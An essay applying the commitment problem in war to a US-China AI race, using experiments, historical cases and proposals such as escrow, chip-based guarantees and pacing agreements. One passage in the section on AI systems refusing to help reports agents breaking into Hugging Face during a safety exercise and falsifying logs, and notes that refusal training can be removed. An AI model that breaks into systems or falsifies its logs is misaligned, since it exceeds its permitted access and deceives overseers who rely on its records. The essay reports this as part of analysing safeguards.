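In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), the political scientist Kai Quek used laboratory games to separate the effects of Fearon's two obstacles, private information and the commitment problem. He compared games with and without each. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

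Quek's result for shifting power supports the claim that a commitment problem can cause conflict even when neither side has private information. It is weaker evidence that secrecy is harmless. Secrecy could have an effect too small for the experiment to detect, and private information can do little further harm if players are going to refuse a deal anyway. Secrets do more damage when power is stable and a deal is within reach, a situation the result does not cover.

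In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley asked whether a commitment problem gets worse when players expect to keep dealing with each other. Many experiments on cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Expecting to play again usually encourages cooperation in that game, because players can punish cheating later. In Fearon's model, the same expectation should make a player whose power is about to fall less willing to cooperate, because that player would have to live with bad terms for longer.

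Two anonymous players divided one point, worth one dollar, in each round. The rising player proposed a division and the declining player accepted or refused. If the declining player refused, each player lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who took the whole point in that round and every later one. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from then on. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 30 per cent chance of continuing in some sessions and 70 per cent in others. The players knew all these numbers.

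With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, the declining player could expect about 2.13 points from refusing at once. Accepting would bring at most 1.56 points, even if the rising player gave away the whole first round, so the model predicts that every offer will fail. With a 30 per cent chance of continuing, refusing was worth only 0.8 points, so the model predicts that the declining player will accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

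Tingley recruited 72 students, half for each version. Each student played every other member of a group of twelve, then played them all again. Students earned an average of $17 in the version with the shorter future and $24 in the other, for about an hour's work.

| First-round offers to the declining player | Set of games | Refused, 30 per cent chance of continuing | Refused, 70 per cent chance of continuing |
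| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | First | 55 per cent | 54 per cent |
| All | Second | 51 per cent | 63 per cent |
| At least 0.5 | First | 38 per cent | 48 per cent |
| At least 0.5 | Second | 45 per cent | 61 per cent |
| At least 0.7 | First | 24 per cent | 43 per cent |
| At least 0.7 | Second | 35 per cent | 61 per cent |

Across all offers, the longer future did not change the refusal rate in the first set of games. In the second set, it raised the rate by 12 percentage points, which is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.08, one-sided test). The effect was larger and clearer among generous offers, where the model predicts the biggest contrast.

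The model was much less accurate about how often players would refuse. With the longer future, 39 per cent of generous offers in the second set succeeded, although refusing was worth more on average. Players who disliked gambling might reasonably have preferred a guaranteed payment. With the shorter future, about half of all offers failed even though a deal was available, partly because rising players offered too little. In the second set, they offered 0.63 on average when they needed to offer 0.73.

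The same power shift took place in both versions, so the comparison measures the effect of a longer future, not of the shift itself. Refusing also used up a smaller share of what the two players could expect to divide in the longer version, about 12 per cent compared with 28 per cent in the shorter one. Quek tested the commitment problem's effect more directly by assigning the problem itself at random, as did Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*.

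These results don't show how a government would behave with its cities at risk. Accepting an offer of 0.7 in the longer version cost a student less than a dollar on average. Practice seems to bring players' choices closer to the model's predictions, so experienced negotiators might be more likely than students to refuse. In a follow-up, Tingley compared students in a game theory class who played before a lecture on repeated games with those who played after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

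The declining player also started with a 70 per cent chance of winning, but a state behind in AI would probably start with worse odds. Refusing a deal in the laboratory always led to the lottery, whereas a trailing state that refuses one does not have to fight.

### Do wars follow expected shifts of power?

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* examines real wars, using a statistical model's predictions of states' future power in place of leaders' forecasts. The better a state's predicted chance of winning a future war against another state, the more likely that other state was to start a war against it.

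That is the direction Powell's theory predicts. But a leader in 1900 may have expected something quite different from what a statistician calculates today. The correlation could also arise because states that expect to be attacked start arming, which makes them look like rising powers that provoked the attack.

*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, finds a relationship in the same direction but calls its practical importance negligible. It tests whether pairs of countries were more likely to begin a militarised dispute in the year before their relative strength changed, using pairs from 1816 to 2010 that were close together or included a major power. The average shift in strength scored 0.08 on the chapter's scale from 0 to 1, and large shifts were rare. For comparison, a country that went from being twice as strong as another to 2.2 times as strong would score about 0.09.

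The weak result is compatible with Powell's theory, because most of the shifts in the data may have been too small to prevent a deal. The chapter also looks only one year ahead and uses the actual change in the balance of power, which leaders may not have foreseen. The outcome it studies includes threats and minor clashes as well as wars. It measures strength with an index of population, steel production, energy use, and military size and spending, which would capture very little of an AI lead.

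*Unfair fights* argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal, and that the moment when a rising state draws level with its rival is not especially dangerous. This may not carry over to a wide gap in AI. The argument depends partly on how the losses from war vary with the initial balance of power. A strong state can often stop a weak one with few losses, as American leaders expected to do in Iraq, but a trailing state in AI would be attacking a stronger rival.

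### Japan in 1941

Quek's historical case is Japan's decision to attack the United States. It resembles the AI problem more closely than most preventive wars do, because Japan was both weaker than the United States and falling further behind.

In 1940 the US Congress approved a huge expansion of the navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, and the United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which in effect cut off the oil exports Japan depended on. The Japanese navy had oil reserves for perhaps two years. Its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told his colleagues that month that Japan had some chance of winning a war at once but that its chances would fall over time.

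Japanese leaders had plenty of information about American strength. That summer a government research institute in Tokyo studied the likely course of a long war and concluded that Japan would lose. More data on shipyards and steel would probably not have changed the decision, because the prospect of being hopelessly outmatched was itself a reason to act soon.

The United States would have had to keep any promise to Japan after the same change in power. In November 1941, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions. American officials considered a three-month truce but never proposed it, and on 26 November they called on Japan to withdraw from all of China and Indochina. Even if the two sides had agreed and oil shipments had resumed, the United States could have stopped them once its new ships were ready, and by then Japan would have been too weak to resist.

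Each side still seriously misjudged the other's resolve. Many Japanese leaders hoped that early defeats would persuade the Americans to accept a negotiated peace instead of fighting on for total victory. If they had known how long the United States would fight, some might have preferred a humiliating settlement. American officials underestimated Japan's willingness to start a war it was likely to lose. Japanese politics also made a settlement harder, because the army refused to abandon conquests in China for which many people had already died.

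The shift in power was also partly an American choice. The United States could have resumed oil exports, which makes the case less like Powell's unavoidable jump in power and more like the build-ups that Debs and Monteiro study. The threat of a Japanese attack did not deter the Americans from rearmament or the embargo, perhaps because they did not take it seriously enough. On balance, the case is good evidence that a weaker state may attack because it expects to fall further behind, but poor evidence that it would do so if each side understood how hard the other was prepared to fight.

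The embargo also shows how economic pressure can worsen a commitment problem. In 1941 it had done little to reduce Japan's ability to fight, but within two years it would have crippled the navy. It therefore enlarged the coming shift in power without greatly reducing what Japan could expect from attacking immediately. Export controls on AI chips could do the same if they weakened a trailing state's future position much more than its present one. However, a government facing nuclear retaliation would have a far stronger reason to hold back than Japan had.

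### Who disarms first?

In 1946 the failure to agree led to an arms race instead of a war. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onwards, and would inspect and license all other atomic activities. States that broke the rules would face punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

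The order of the steps was central. Other countries would accept the controls first, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Only then would it stop making new ones and dispose of those it had.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would first ban nuclear weapons, then destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and arrange controls afterwards. The Soviet government also objected to losing its veto and to letting an authority dominated by the United States and its friends manage part of the Soviet economy. In December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they could not take effect without Soviet consent.

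Under either sequence, one side had to rely on what the other would do later. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, and it could not have forced them to give those up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Even after full compliance, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, so the United States could probably have rearmed first if the treaty had collapsed.

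A better sequence probably would not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. He also had a reason to refuse that falls under the information problem, because inspectors would have seen how badly the war had weakened the Soviet Union.

Neither side expected the American nuclear monopoly to last, but they could not know when it would end. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, while many scientists expected it to take about five. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. Everyone could see who was ahead in 1946, but this did not lead to an agreement, because the Soviet Union expected to close the gap and the American plan for international control would have stopped it from doing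 so. A state that expected to fall further behind in AI would have less to gain by waiting. It would also have more reason to worry about a treaty that let the leader fulfill its final obligation last, since each delay would leave the trailing state less able to insist that the leader do so.

### Ukraine signs in Budapest

Ukraine accepted the kind of bargain that the Soviet Union had rejected. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it.

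Ukrainian negotiators wanted binding guarantees, but the United States would offer only "assurances", which did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If a dispute arose over the commitments, the signatories would consult each other. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek action by the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

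The danger was visible beforehand. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to reconquer it, and many Ukrainian politicians had similar fears. Ukraine signed anyway, largely because refusing looked worse. Russia still controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing, so it could not afford to take over and maintain the arsenal. Keeping the weapons would also have isolated the country from the governments whose aid it needed. In return for signing, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and help dismantling the missiles.

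If this was a commitment problem, Russia broke its promise once it had recovered from the crisis of the 1990s and Ukraine had handed over its main bargaining chip. But this explanation is incomplete. Russia was already much stronger than Ukraine in 1994, and it is unclear how much the transfer changed the balance of power, since Ukraine could not have fired the missiles without first gaining control of them. Russia did not annex Crimea until twenty years later, after Ukraine had moved closer to the European Union. Vladimir Putin claimed in 2014 that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had no such agreement.

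It made little difference to Ukraine whether Russia had always been likely to break its word when that became advantageous or its aims changed later, because Ukraine could not punish Russia in either case. A state that trails in AI can likewise sign a treaty because its alternatives are poor, but this doesn't make the leader's promise any more reliable, so the signature would not prove that the trailing state trusts the leader.

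### When the declining state gives way

Japan, the Baruch Plan and the Budapest Memorandum are famous largely because they turned out badly. Peaceful shifts of power produce fewer crises and are easier to overlook. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 out of 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power had ended in war. Researchers at New York University have re-examined his count. Even if each case is correctly classified, 16 well-known rivalries are not a random sample, so the 75 per cent figure shouldn't serve as the probability of a war between the United States and China.

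One of Allison's four peaceful cases is Britain's response to the rise of the United States. By the 1890s the American economy had overtaken the British one. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a dispute over Venezuela's border to arbitration, and President Grover Cleveland hinted at war. Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1901 it gave up its right to share control of a canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sided with the Americans, which infuriated Canada. The Royal Navy then withdrew most of its ships from the region.

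The British government could see where this was leading and still preferred it to war. Kim and Morrow argue that expected shifts in power should normally pass peacefully, because the declining state grants the rising state's demands as they arise and grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. Their account requires that concessions can keep pace with the change in power. Britain had decades to adjust, and most of what it gave up was of limited value to it. The canal mattered more, since it would let the US Navy move quickly between two oceans, but it did not open until 1914.

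Several other things favoured peace. Canada would have been very hard to defend, Britain depended on American food, and the growing German fleet was a more urgent threat. Many people in both countries also thought of a war between them as almost a civil war. We cannot tell from a single case which of these mattered most. If the main reason was a shared language and similar politics, the case gives little reason to expect a similar outcome between the United States and China.

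The United States did eventually use its strength against Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956, when it withheld financial support until Britain agreed to end its invasion of Egypt. Britain was humiliated, but its independence was never in danger. It had given up much of its standing as a great power without fighting the United States to keep it. A trailing state in AI might do the same if it were confident of keeping its independence and had time to adjust, but it would have much less time if the gap widened over months.

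An ocean also separated Britain from the rising power. France had no such protection from West Germany. *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts* (Fuerst, 2010) considers West Germany's recovery between 1949 and 1955 as a peaceful case. Germany had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940, and its economy was growing quickly again. The French parliament rejected one plan for German rearmament in August 1954 but accepted another within months. Under the second plan, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory and placed its forces under NATO command, while Britain promised to keep troops on the continent. American and British soldiers were already stationed in West Germany, so France did not have to depend on German goodwill alone.

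## Which promises could still bind a leader that has grown much stronger?

If the United States or China gained a decisive strategic advantage, probably no third party could reassure the other the way allied troops in West Germany reassured France. The leader would have to bind itself in some other way.

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make one narrow promise believable, which they call *restraint*. It would promise not to use AI to threaten the survival of rival states, even if it could easily do so. Restraint does not require the leader to share its wealth or preserve the balance of power, so it should be one of the easier promises to keep. A leader that cannot make even this promise believable will struggle to convince rivals of more generous ones.

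Two difficulties affect all of these commitment devices. A penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what the leader could later gain from dominance. The leader's aims may also change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes what current officials want. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so a rival has little evidence of how the leader's officials would use it.

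### Four kinds of cost

In Patell and Guest's model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the trailing state then either attacks or lets the leader gain a decisive advantage. Suppose each side would lose 10 points in a conflict, and the trailing state would lose 40 if it fell under the leader's control. An aggressive leader would gain 50 from taking control, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The trailing state attacks if it thinks the risk of domination is above 25 per cent, because a 25 per cent chance of losing 40 is as bad as a certain loss of 10.

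*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The last column of the table applies this classification to the example.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Smallest cost that would hold back an aggressive leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Research on AI systems that respect other states' sovereignty | No amount is enough |
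| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | No amount is enough |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | 50 |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets in escrow | 50 |

A public pledge binds the leader because breaking it would damage the leader's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. The leader would still lose something by breaking its pledge, since Americans might prefer being rich and admired to ruling as tyrants. But a trailing state would take a large risk by relying on that preference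 alone.

Money that the leader has already spent is even less reassuring. Costly signals usually work because the honest sender gains more from being believed, but here the dishonest sender gains more. Suppose the trailing state trusted any leader that paid a fixed sum in advance and attacked any that did not. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the conflict. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the same conflict and then gain 50 from dominance. It would therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make, and the payment would not show the trailing state which kind of leader it faced.

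This result depends on both kinds of leader losing the same amount by making the payment. An aggressive leader would lose more by scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for conquest, because it would want them later. However, a leader with much better AI might be able to replace them quickly.

Paying in instalments does not help, because the leader owes the money whether or not it keeps its promise. Quek adds that a state may be able to stop paying, which would create a second commitment problem. An annual share of the leader's AI profits would have this weakness.

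Reducible costs are more promising. Quek's examples involve threats. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately but would lose fewer people in a war, so its threat to fight is more believable. Patell and Guest reverse this so that the leader recovers the cost by holding back.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read about a country that threatened war over some territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. High costs of every kind made the threat more believable, but among low costs, only reducible ones did. This gives some support to escrow, though participants judged threats rather than promises of restraint, and the scenario did not mention a coming change in power.

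Patell and Guest find one case in which a signal could expose an aggressive leader. Such a leader might fear that if it left its advantage unused, its rival would catch up and become a threat. If it feared this more than a war now, and if the penalty for breaking its promise were at least 60, it would refuse to make a binding promise. The refusal would reveal its aggression, but the trailing state would then attack, so the signal would not keep the peace.

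A change of aims matters most when the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive leader, because the trailing state then depends on the leader remaining restrained. In the example, the trailing state attacks if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance of a change for the worse, even if it is sure that the present leader is sincere. A 10 per cent chance of such a change at each of the next three elections would give a combined chance of about 27 per cent. A penalty of 50 would remove this worry, but only if no later leader valued dominance at more than 50.

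### Putting assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. Suppose the United States deposits assets worth 60 in a neutral country. An aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominance but lose the 60, so it would keep its promise.

The arrangement could fail in several ways. If the neutral country had already returned half of the assets on schedule, the United States would lose only 30. If the United States had a 30 per cent chance of seizing the assets back by force, its expected loss would be 42. If AI doubled the value of dominance to 100, even the full deposit would be too small.

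Patell and Guest suggest that the United States house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely. They would also become more valuable as AI became more useful, which would help the penalty keep up with the gain from breaking the promise. But the chips would go out of date, and the United States might build enough chips at home to make the loss bearable.

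To stop the host from destroying the chips, an aggressive United States would have to strike both its rival and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. But the host is also a weak point, because it might reasonably decide to do nothing rather than destroy the property of the most powerful state in the world just after that state had attacked someone else.

An automatic penalty would take this decision away from the host. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival might be able to trigger the switch with false evidence, and the United States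 could build new data centres without one.

### Could laws outlast a change of government?

Laws and official procedures address the danger that the leader's aims will change. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, give Congress fuller oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. These measures might delay a president who wanted to exploit an AI advantage and give opponents a chance to object.

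Laws that require Congress to approve an attack would probably not stop a determined president. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 without Congress's prior approval. Such a law might also fail to cover an attack by AI. One bill from 2014 applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-led attack might involve no troops and end sooner. A later Congress could also repeal any of these laws.

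Passing new rules for AI-derived weapons could even alarm a rival. As Patell and Guest point out, the rival might take the rules as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

### Could AI systems refuse to help?

The devices described so far try to make the leader unwilling to overpower its rival, but leave it able to do so. A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step taken now that makes a later abuse of power very difficult or impossible, rather than just penalizing it. If it worked, it would hold even if the prize grew or a more aggressive government took office, because neither change would restore the lost ability.

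American developers could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower other states, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or the systems could have these abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose, even if the government ordered it.

Neither version is currently reliable. Dangerous abilities may emerge as systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them. Training a system to refuse does not always work, and anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo that training. Systems can also act in ways their developers did not intend. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to conceal their activity, according to *US, China plan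 AI incident channel*, an article from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA.

Even if the guarantee worked, the trailing state would need proof. To get it, that state would have to examine the leader's most advanced systems, but the leader would want to hide how it built them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove how someone was using them, or block forbidden uses, without revealing everything else. Two rival blocs could each supply one of a pair of processors, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Patell and Guest say the technology might take several years to develop.

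Rivals would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Suppose inspectors thoroughly tested one device in every thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. If the cheat altered a single device, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Secretly training a large model would take many altered devices, but one might be enough to copy an existing model out of the protected system.

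The trailing state would also have to rule out secret projects, because one hidden system without the guarantee could make the restrictions on all the others ineffective. This would mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the leader's territory, and satellites may miss smaller sites.

Inspecting AI systems would not solve the problem of dual-use inventions. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes efforts to use AI to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials would have many peaceful uses, but they could also make it practical to deploy sensitive magnetic detectors that help locate submarines. An AI system could therefore refuse every request to design a weapon and still help the leader threaten its rival's nuclear forces. To prevent this, the leader would have to give up a great deal of useful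 research.

The guarantee would also have to survive as AI systems helped build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would refuse to help build a successor that didn't follow the same rule. They think this would be extremely hard and possibly dangerous. Developers may need to change a system's goals after discovering a mistake, and a method that made respect for sovereignty permanent could also make much worse principles permanent.

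Weapons might be easier to restrict than AI systems. An *active shield* is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner might try to fake an attack to trigger it, while an enemy might try to hide a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only need to detect its own location, which is simpler. But such restrictions would protect the trailing state only if they covered a large part of the leader's arsenal and the leader could not secretly build unrestricted replacements.

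### What would the trailing state still have after a breach?

A leader that broke a pledge or forfeited a deposit would suffer a loss, but the trailing state would be no better able to protect itself. Other arrangements change the balance of power, so the trailing state would have some means of protecting itself if the leader broke its promise.

The simplest option is for the leader to transfer something valuable in advance. In the example based on Powell's model, an extra payment at the start would have made a deal possible, and the trailing state would keep that money even if the leader later broke its other promises.

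Money alone would not weaken the leader later. Transferring chips and factories to the trailing state might. If the transfer held the leader's future chance of winning to 79 per cent instead of 90, a deal would be possible without the extra payment. The trailing state would keep the equipment after a breach, but chips soon become outdated. If computing per watt continued to multiply by 1.6 each year, a chip made five years from now would do about ten times as much work per unit of electricity as one made today. The trailing state would therefore need the means to make new chips as well as a stock of old ones.

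The trailing state could also break the agreement after an advance transfer, by keeping the equipment and then attacking or continuing to race. The leader could limit its losses by transferring the equipment in batches and checking compliance after each one. But the more it held back, the less the trailing state would have if the leader stopped delivering.

A promise to share AI models would be easy to break if the trailing state used them through the leader's data centres, because the leader could cut off access immediately. If the trailing state had a full copy of a model, it would keep it after a breach, but it could also remove the safeguards and use the model to develop weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a compromise in which the leader shares a protected copy that runs on secure chips in the trailing state. The leader could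 not withdraw the model or see how the trailing state used it, and the trailing state could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

After a breach, though, the trailing state would have an ageing model while the leader developed better ones. The chips might enforce a rule that nobody could deploy a new model before sharing it, but enforcement would be difficult without a third party that both sides trusted. Even if every model were shared, the two states would not be equal, because the one with more chips could run more copies.

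Current American policy makes such sharing unlikely. VOA reports that President Donald Trump does not want to share the US technological lead with China.

A mutual veto would let the trailing state respond to a breach directly. Each side's AI chips would need regular permission from the other to keep working, so either state could shut down much of the other's computing power without attacking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this to a less explosive form of MAIM. The trailing state could threaten a shutdown to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But the threat would work only against chips in the scheme, so the leader would have good reason to build others in secret. Both governments might also be reluctant to let a rival switch off a large part of their economy.

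### Slowing down together

A pacing agreement could limit the size of AI models, the computing power used to train them, or the total capacity of data centres. If the leader broke the agreement, the trailing state would still have its own AI programme and could resume the race from close behind.

Such limits might slow the gap's growth without stopping it. Researchers would still find better algorithms, and the state with more computing power could use more AI to look for them. In the earlier calculations, delay alone did little to reassure a trailing state that cares greatly about the distant future. A pacing agreement therefore has to limit the size of the lead as well as how fast it grows.

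Pruet and colleagues consider a leader that can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. As in Powell's analysis, the trailing state has more reason to attack if the shift is abrupt than if it is gradual. Either way, the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is valuable for much more than defence. The leader could therefore be least willing to sign the agreement that would most reassure the trailing state.

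Pruet and colleagues also propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect its country's computing power to national purposes in an emergency. This could help the trailing state judge how much warning it would get if the leader abandoned a pacing agreement. A week's warning would help little if the trailing state needed six months to restart its own projects.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a leader would much prefer to guarantee only the trailing state's sovereignty, for example by promising not to develop known technologies that threaten nuclear deterrents. But unforeseen technologies could later threaten those deterrents too, and by then the trailing state might be far behind in wealth and technology. It may therefore insist on limits to the overall gap while it still has some bargaining power.

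### Protecting the ability to retaliate

If the leader breaks a promise, the trailing state doesn't need the leader's cooperation to use nuclear forces that can survive an attack. But these forces protect the trailing state's independence much better than they protect its share of the wealth from AI.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences, partly to preserve each side's ability to retaliate. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Russia could not stop the withdrawal, but it still had a large nuclear arsenal. A similar treaty could cover AI-assisted missile defences that both sides can foresee. Ruling out unforeseen threats would be much harder, because the trailing state would have to monitor the leader's entire research system.

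Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines promises with physical protection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a foundation for further steps.

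He therefore adds better intelligence about rival programmes, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience means protecting power grids and other critical systems as well as AI facilities, and being able to retaliate in several ways, so that an attacker could not expect to escape the consequences.

Mazarr designed this strategy for the United States, so it mainly describes how the leader could protect itself. It would do more to solve the commitment problem if China similarly protected its own infrastructure and nuclear forces. If the leader then broke its promise, the trailing state would still have a working society and the means to retaliate. The strategy also depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr forecasts, because continued investment might not be enough if one state suddenly pulled far ahead.

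### How doubt makes a promise easier to believe

Patell and Guest think that major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs may make a credible promise of restraint possible even in the hardest case, where a rival is certain of the coming advantage. They consider it more realistic that rivals will be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and how it would use it.

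Such doubt makes the task easier. In the earlier example, the trailing state attacks if the overall risk of abuse reaches 25 per cent. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader would abuse a decisive advantage. If the leader is certain to gain one, the overall risk is also 40 per cent, and a combination of pledges, laws and escrow that reduced the chance of abuse to 30 per cent would not prevent an attack. But if the trailing state thought the leader had only an 80 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, the same measures would reduce the overall risk from 32 to 24 per cent, and it would not attack.

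The 25 per cent threshold depends on the cost of conflict. If fighting would cost the trailing state 30 instead of 10, it would tolerate a risk of up to 75 per cent. It would also need less reassurance if it expected to catch up within a few years, since the leader would have to show restraint only until then.

As in the inspection example, proof of a coming jump in power would remove some of this helpful doubt. A leader would therefore do better to offer guarantees while its future advantage is still uncertain. Its rival would need less reassurance then, and the leader might agree more readily to limits on power it was not yet sure of gaining.

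## When would a trailing state sign anyway?

A trailing state can accept a promise it does not fully believe. It has to compare what it would get by signing, allowing for the chance of betrayal, with what it would get by refusing. If it would get very little by refusing, signing may be the better choice.

In the example, the benefits are worth 10 and the leader will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a conflict next period. Suppose the leader hands over all of the current period's benefits, worth 1, and promises a further share worth 3 today. If it later breaks the promise and leaves the trailing state only what that state could secure by fighting, the further share is worth 0.81. The trailing state gets 4 if the leader keeps its word and 1.81 if it doesn't. If the trailing state could secure 3.6 by fighting now, it would have to be about 82 per cent sure that the leader would keep its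 word before signing, but if it could secure only 1.8, it would sign even if it were certain that the leader would cheat.

### When the lead is already overwhelming

If the leader already has an 80 per cent chance of winning and conflict destroys 10 per cent of the benefits, the trailing state can secure only 1.8 by fighting. If the leader's chance will then rise to 90 per cent, it can credibly promise its rival up to 2.71. That limit is the same as when the leader started at 60 per cent, because it depends on the leader's future strength. A deal is now possible because the trailing state has less to gain by fighting than it did in the 60 per cent case.

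| Leader's chance now | Leader's chance next period | What the trailing state can secure now | Most the leader can credibly leave it | Does a deal exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 3.6 | 2.71 | No |
| 70 per cent | 90 per cent | 2.7 | 2.71 | Barely |
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 1.8 | 2.71 | Yes |
| 80 per cent | 100 per cent | 1.8 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.9 | 1.9 | Yes |

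Once the leader's chance of winning reaches about 79 per cent in this example, even a jump to certain victory cannot prevent a deal. If both states are very patient, the threshold is about 89 per cent.

The trailing state would get poor terms. If the leader sets them, it has to offer only slightly more than 1.8, and if it also sets the terms after the jump, the trailing state can get at most 1.81 overall. The trailing state may sign only because its alternatives are worse, as may have been true of Ukraine in 1994.

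The trailing state is most likely to refuse earlier, when it can still do something about the lead but expects to lose that ability soon. A leader that put off serious bargaining until its lead was overwhelming, so that its rival would accept less, would first have to get through the period when the rival has most reason to act. A rival that noticed the delay would have even more reason to act.

### What refusal offers short of war

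These figures are based on the assumption that a trailing state will fight if it refuses a deal. But it has other options that would harm it less than fighting, and it will sign only if the deal is better than the best of them.

The trailing state could keep racing. Suppose racing would hold the leader's chance of winning next period to 75 per cent instead of 90. The trailing state could then secure 2.25 by force rather than 0.9, a difference worth about 1.2 today. A deal that requires it to stop has to compensate it for that difference, minus the cost of racing.

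How hard it is for China to keep racing depends heavily on chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. He says they have ordered few of them while building up their own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent speaks for the leading state, so his estimate of the gap isn't neutral, but the new rules do make racing harder for China.

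Espionage is cheaper than independent research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites analysts who think spying could make any advantage short-lived. But a stolen model only matches what the leader had at the time of the theft. A trailing state can also sign a treaty and keep spying, which makes signing less risky for it but gives the leader a reason to share less.

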